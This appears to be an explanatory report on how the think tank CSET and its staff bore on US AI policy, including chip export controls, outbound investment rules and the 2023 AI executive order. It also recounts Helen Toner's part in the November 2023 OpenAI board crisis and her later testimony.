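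More importantly, the rule can be explained without longtermism. Trump's officials had already restricted Huawei and its suppliers for ordinary national security reasons. Biden and Sullivan wanted an advantage over a military rival, and both parties in Congress approved. Longtermists in the administration may have cared more about AI than their colleagues did, which could help explain why the rule singled out AI chips, but no published document shows that this concern was decisive.

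### American investment in Chinese AI

In February 2023 Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of CSET published *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies*. Using Crunchbase, a commercial database of company funding, they counted 167 American investors in 401 deals from 2015 to 2021, about 17 percent of all investments in Chinese AI companies during those years. The deals were worth $40.2 billion in total, or 37 percent of the money the companies had raised. The American share of that $40.2 billion is unclear because most deals had several investors and Crunchbase rarely shows how much each one paid. Weinstein and Luong therefore asked for more detailed data.

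Six months later, on August 9, Biden signed an order on outbound investment, directing the Treasury Department to ban some American investments in Chinese semiconductor, quantum and AI companies and to require investors to report others. The reporting requirement would give the government some of the information that the two researchers had found missing. CSET says the order "ultimately reflected some of the same policies" that the researchers had recommended, and that congressional and executive officials had read the report.

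The timing weighs against crediting the report with a larger role. CSET says it came out "at the height" of the debate. Senators John Cornyn and Bob Casey had proposed screening outbound investments in 2021, and Sullivan had said in September 2022 that the administration was working out an approach. Weinstein and Luong were not in the government, although Chhabra, who led its policy on outbound investment, had once worked at CSET. The report's figures probably helped officials define and defend a policy they had already chosen.

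### The executive order on AI

The best-known provision of Biden's October 30, 2023, executive order on AI owes less to CSET's research. It required any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the Commerce Department about its plans, its protection of the finished model against theft, and the results of its safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. By outside estimates, no model then on the market had been trained with 10^26 operations.

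The drafters used compute as a rough measure of danger because a company can estimate it before training a model, but nobody can be sure what the model will do until it exists. In December 2023 Politico reported that researchers at RAND had played a key role in drafting the order. It cited a recording of an internal RAND meeting and an AI researcher who knew about the drafting. Matheny was running RAND by then, and Open Philanthropy had given it more than $15 million that year. This links the order to CSET's founder and main donor, but not to CSET's research.

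At the time, CSET was publishing work that questioned how much AI progress depends on compute. *The Main Resource Is the Human* reports CSET's survey of more than 400 people working in AI. Respondents tended to see their work as limited more by a shortage of skilled people than by a shortage of compute. CSET's annual report presented this as a "counternarrative" to the belief that progress depends only on more computing power. In the same report, Murdick warned of "groupthink" about compute and AI governance. Some of the survey team raised the question of compute's importance at a leading AI conference in February 2024.

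The survey's findings are consistent with the threshold. It covered researchers across the field, most of whom will never train a model close to 10^26 operations, while the order was aimed at the few companies that might. The largest laboratories can be short of chips even if a typical researcher's main shortage is of colleagues. But CSET staff published these findings, which is evidence against the claim that CSET pressed the government to regulate AI by compute.

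Two other parts of the order are closer to CSET's work. One directed agencies to make it easier for foreign AI experts to get visas. CSET had long studied immigration, and in May 2023 the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president, highlighted CSET's recommendations on the subject. Technology companies and universities wanted much the same. The other part would have made American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. In 2021 Khan had proposed vetting large cloud customers, and was later an adviser at Commerce, the department responsible for the rule. President Trump had also ordered identity checks on foreign cloud customers in January 2021, though his aim was to stop hackers. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the first day of his second term.

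The clearest documented links between CSET's research and Biden-era policy are on smaller matters. According to CSET's 2023 report, the White House's updated plan for AI research that year cited Ali Crawford's work on using prize competitions to encourage innovation.

### What became of the controls

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a separate rule on AI chip sales worldwide, known as the "diffusion" rule. It sorted countries into three tiers with different access to advanced chips and models. ITIF (2025), a technology think tank critical of the controls, said this expanded them "to an almost comical extent". On May 13, 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. The 2022 controls on China remained in place.

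The equipment controls have since become stricter in some ways. In August 2025 the Commerce Department said that Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix would need individual licenses to ship equipment to their own factories in China. Khan had wanted to treat such factories leniently.

The chip controls have loosened. In April 2025 the department blocked the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed to comply with the rules, and in July it reversed that decision. The government was to receive 15 percent of the revenue. According to Brookings' *Ball game's over*, the Chinese authorities then told companies not to buy the H20, and NVIDIA stopped making it. In December Trump decided to allow sales of the more powerful H200. He saw less risk in it because Huawei already offered systems of comparable performance, according to a person familiar with the decision cited in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve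 Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025). Exporters still need a license, but in January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review.

Huawei's progress is the kind of import substitution that Matheny predicted in 2019. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that China would have pursued it anyway, because Beijing had already learned the danger of relying on American technology from Trump's first-term measures against Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE. In his view, the controls were meant to keep China short of chips in the meantime, and the AI race would be much closer without the controls.

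## What part did Helen Toner play in the OpenAI board crisis?

Toner directed strategy at CSET, but her best-known use of power in 2023 was as one of the six directors of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. She had joined its board in 2021, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of her former employer Open Philanthropy, invited her to take over his seat.

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors, but the nonprofit's board still controlled the whole organization. OpenAI (2023) described the board's main responsibility as advancing OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work) benefits all of humanity. The independent directors held no equity, and Microsoft had committed $13 billion but had no vote. Four directors could therefore dismiss the chief executive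 without any investor's approval.

Three of the six directors were founders of OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors were Toner; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur and adjunct scientist at RAND.

### "Decoding Intentions"

In October 2023 CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, which Toner wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. They wanted to help policymakers judge whether a government or company means what it says about AI, and their answer relies on costly signals. A costly signal is a statement or action that will lose the sender money, reputation or political support if it backs down. An observer learns much less from an ordinary promise, because an insincere sender can make one without risking such a loss.

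The paper describes four ways in which a signal can be costly:

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | on breaking a public commitment | a company's public pledge to test its models |
| Sunk costs | at the start, with no refund | building a large testing facility |
| Installment costs | over time, after the commitment | continuing to account for the AI chips in a data center |
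| Reducible costs | at the start, but later benefits can offset them | investing in models whose workings are easier to interpret |

Most of the paper is about governments. Two of its three case studies cover military AI and American efforts to promote democratic values in AI. The trouble came from the third, which is about companies that release language models.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also published a "system card", a long document about the model's risks. Toner and her co-authors thought the card had done little to convince outsiders that OpenAI cared about safety, because the earlier release of ChatGPT had made a stronger impression. They also mentioned complaints about copyright, the working conditions of data labelers, and how easily users could get around the safety controls.

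Anthropic, by contrast, had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar. The authors classed the revenue it gave up as an installment cost, and thought the delay showed that Anthropic wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". This is a generous reading, since a company may also delay a product for commercial or technical reasons. But even if the analysis was sound, it was odd for an OpenAI director to put her name to it.

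### Altman's objection

New York Times reporters interviewed more than 25 people who knew about the events for *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. They found that Altman had called Toner to tell her the paper "could cause problems", because the Federal Trade Commission had begun investigating how OpenAI collected data. Toner said the paper was merely academic and offered to write the board an apology. Altman accepted, then emailed OpenAI's executives that he had reprimanded her and that he and Toner disagreed about the damage.

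Altman had some grounds for complaint, because Toner, a director, had publicly criticized the company's products during a federal investigation. Sutskever testified on October 1, 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*) that publishing the paper had been "a strange thing for her to do" and close to "obviously inappropriate". He had discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board and had supported the idea at least once. In Toner's defense, she had written the paper in her job at CSET, and a director of a nonprofit with a public mission does not have to promote its products.

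The argument became more serious when Altman spoke to the other directors. People who knew about the conversations told the reporters he had said McCauley wanted Toner off the board. When the directors asked McCauley, she said this was "absolutely false". An OpenAI spokesperson said Altman remembered the conversations significantly differently. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays a similar account from The New Yorker, in which Altman played directors off against each other to get rid of Toner.

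### Five days in November

On November 16 Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo held a 15-minute video call and voted one by one to remove Altman. They told him at about noon the next day. They moved quickly and in secret because they feared he would rally his contacts against them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company within hours.

The board said in its public statement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. OpenAI's outside lawyer had advised the directors to say little. When about 15 executives demanded an explanation that afternoon, the directors told them that Altman had lied but that they could not elaborate for legal reasons. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said it could not be the directors' duty to let the company die. Toner replied, "The destruction of the company could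 be consistent with the board's mission."

That was a defensible view of a nonprofit director's duties, but a disastrous thing to tell people whose jobs were at stake and who had seen no evidence against Altman.

On November 18 the directors asked Altman to help steady the company and began to discuss his return. Mira Murati, the technology chief they had made interim chief executive, told them she could not continue. On November 19 Altman and his allies set a deadline for the directors to resign. The directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, who had argued for developing AI slowly. Just before midnight Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman.

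By the next morning more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

The two sides reached a deal late on November 21, San Francisco time. Altman returned as chief executive without a seat on the board and accepted an independent investigation. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined him.

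### Why did the directors do it?

Many people at first blamed the paper. Toner gave it a smaller role in a May 2024 podcast, her first long interview on the subject, which Hetzner (2024) reported for Fortune in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. She said that after the paper came out, Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board, which further damaged their trust in him. But she said the directors were by then "already talking pretty seriously about whether we needed to fire him". If she is right, Altman's response to the paper gave them another example of conduct that already worried them.

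Toner has an obvious reason to play down her own quarrel with Altman, but others had separate complaints. Sutskever, who had no reason to defend the paper, compiled a 52-page memo about Altman for the independent directors. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, a news report on the 2026 trial, Murati had also complained. McCauley told the court that Altman had lied to another director by saying that McCauley wanted Toner removed.

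Toner's main explanation is that all four directors who voted against Altman had stopped trusting him after years of incidents, each of which he could explain away. On the podcast she accused him of years of withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board". She said the directors learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund.

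Taylor and Summers rejected her claims in The Economist that month. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. They also said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. Their account of the release helps explain why nobody thought to warn the board, but it doesn't contradict Toner. Their experience with Altman covers only the period after his return, when he had good reason to be open with his new directors.

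The closest thing to a neutral judgment came from the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the board's statement had accurately given its reasons for firing Altman, and that the cause was a breakdown of trust between him and the directors. It found that the directors had acted within their authority, but in haste, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

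Both sides could find support in the summary of WilmerHale's review. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024), while OpenAI's new board expressed full confidence in Altman and returned him to the board. The summary does not say which of Altman's statements WilmerHale examined or whether they were true, and OpenAI has not published the full report. Taylor and Summers chose the firm and oversaw the review, as OpenAI (2023) explained when it began. They had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, though the old directors had agreed to their appointment.

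WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. Toner denied that a technical breakthrough had frightened the board. Both accounts count against the popular theory that the directors had seen a dangerous new system and tried to stop it.

Some of the statements the directors distrusted did concern safety. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. The trial report adds that GPT-4's deployment in India was another of the board's "red flags". These accounts are compatible with WilmerHale's finding, because the directors could have worried about being misled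 on safety checks without thinking that GPT-4 itself was dangerous.

### What the witnesses said under oath

The directors later had to answer questions in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI in 2018. He accused Altman and the company of abandoning its nonprofit purpose. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and in early May the jury watched a recording of Toner's deposition.

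Her sworn account was close to the one she gave on the podcast. She said there was "no one single cause" (Fortune, 2026) and that the process began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes her fuller list of reasons, which does not include the paper: Altman's honesty and candor, his resistance to oversight, his manipulation of board processes, and complaints about his management from two members of his inner team.

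Toner said she first heard of ChatGPT's release when an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. According to the Daily Journal, she also testified that the board learned of the launch from social media and that she was used to the board not being informed about things.

Musk's lawyer asked Altman on the stand whether he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman answered, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He acknowledged having heard that people called him a liar.

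The jury decided on May 18 that Musk had sued too late, Fortune (2026) reported, and did not rule on the merits of his complaint. In their testimony, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever were still describing serious problems with Altman's conduct more than a year after the crisis, when a false answer could have had legal consequences. Sutskever's evidence is particularly credible because he had disapproved of Toner's paper and had publicly regretted the vote.

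### Did CSET or effective altruism direct the vote?

This theory has real connections behind it. Toner had succeeded a co-founder of Open Philanthropy on the board, and the Times reporters described her as part of the effective altruist community. McCauley had a post at RAND, which Matheny ran and Open Philanthropy funded. Shear's views on slowing AI down would have appealed to many effective altruists, but he was the directors' second choice. Their first choice, Murati, already ran OpenAI's research and products, so she was an unlikely choice if they wanted to stop its work.

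Sutskever testified in a deposition that after the vote the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, an OpenAI rival in which Moskovitz had invested. He remembered the other directors as much more supportive of the idea than he was, and Toner as the most supportive. Toner answered on social media that this was false. According to the Marketing AI Institute, she denied having arranged the call with Anthropic and disagreed that the other directors had favored a merger. The talks soon collapsed. They took place after Altman's removal, when OpenAI seemed about to lose most of its staff, so they are poor evidence of why the directors had voted to remove him.

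The vote count is a bigger problem for the theory, because Toner and McCauley had two of the six votes and needed both Sutskever and D'Angelo. Sutskever did fear that AI could wipe out humanity, but he was a founder of OpenAI with his own grievances against Altman, and weeks earlier he had been willing to see Toner go. D'Angelo kept his seat in the settlement, and Altman would have had little reason to accept that if he thought D'Angelo was part of an outside plot.

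Toner's beliefs may well have affected how she judged Altman. Someone who thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic has more reason to insist that its makers tell their overseers the truth. Acting on that belief is different from taking orders from a movement, and no published document or testimony shows that Open Philanthropy or anyone at CSET asked for the vote or knew of it in advance. CSET's documented part in the crisis is the paper, which it published under its own name.

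### Toner's public role since the crisis

Losing her seat made Toner much better known. In 2024 she spoke at the TED conference on how to make good AI policy when nobody can predict the technology. On May 26, The Economist published *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, in which Toner and McCauley (2024) argued that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They wrote that they had joined the board hoping OpenAI's structure could be a model for other companies.

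The article goes further than *Decoding Intentions*. OpenAI's nonprofit board was a kind of costly signal, because the company had limited its own control by giving outsiders the power to fire its chief executive. When they did, employees and Microsoft reversed the decision in five days. Toner could reasonably conclude that voluntary commitments need to be backed by law, but her critics could just as reasonably answer that a board with better evidence, or one willing to share what it had, might have won.

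On September 17, 2024, Toner testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee alongside former employees of AI companies. She said the leading companies were seriously trying to build artificial general intelligence, an aim people outside the industry tended to dismiss. She asked Congress to require more disclosure from developers of high-stakes AI, support independent audits and protect employees who report dangers. She also recommended research on how to test AI, more technical experts in government, and clearer rules on who is liable for harm. She had complained about having to rely on OpenAI's chief executive to find out what the company was doing, and several of these measures would help outsiders find out in other ways.

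Toner had testified to the congressional U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in June 2019, a few months after CSET opened. She has been invited to testify more often since the crisis. CSET lists her testimony to a House Judiciary subcommittee in May 2025, on security and transparency for the most advanced American AI, and to the Senate Judiciary Committee on April 22, 2026.

Toner began leading CSET in September 2025. CSET still called her its interim executive director at the time of the April 2026 hearing, but by August its website listed her as executive director.
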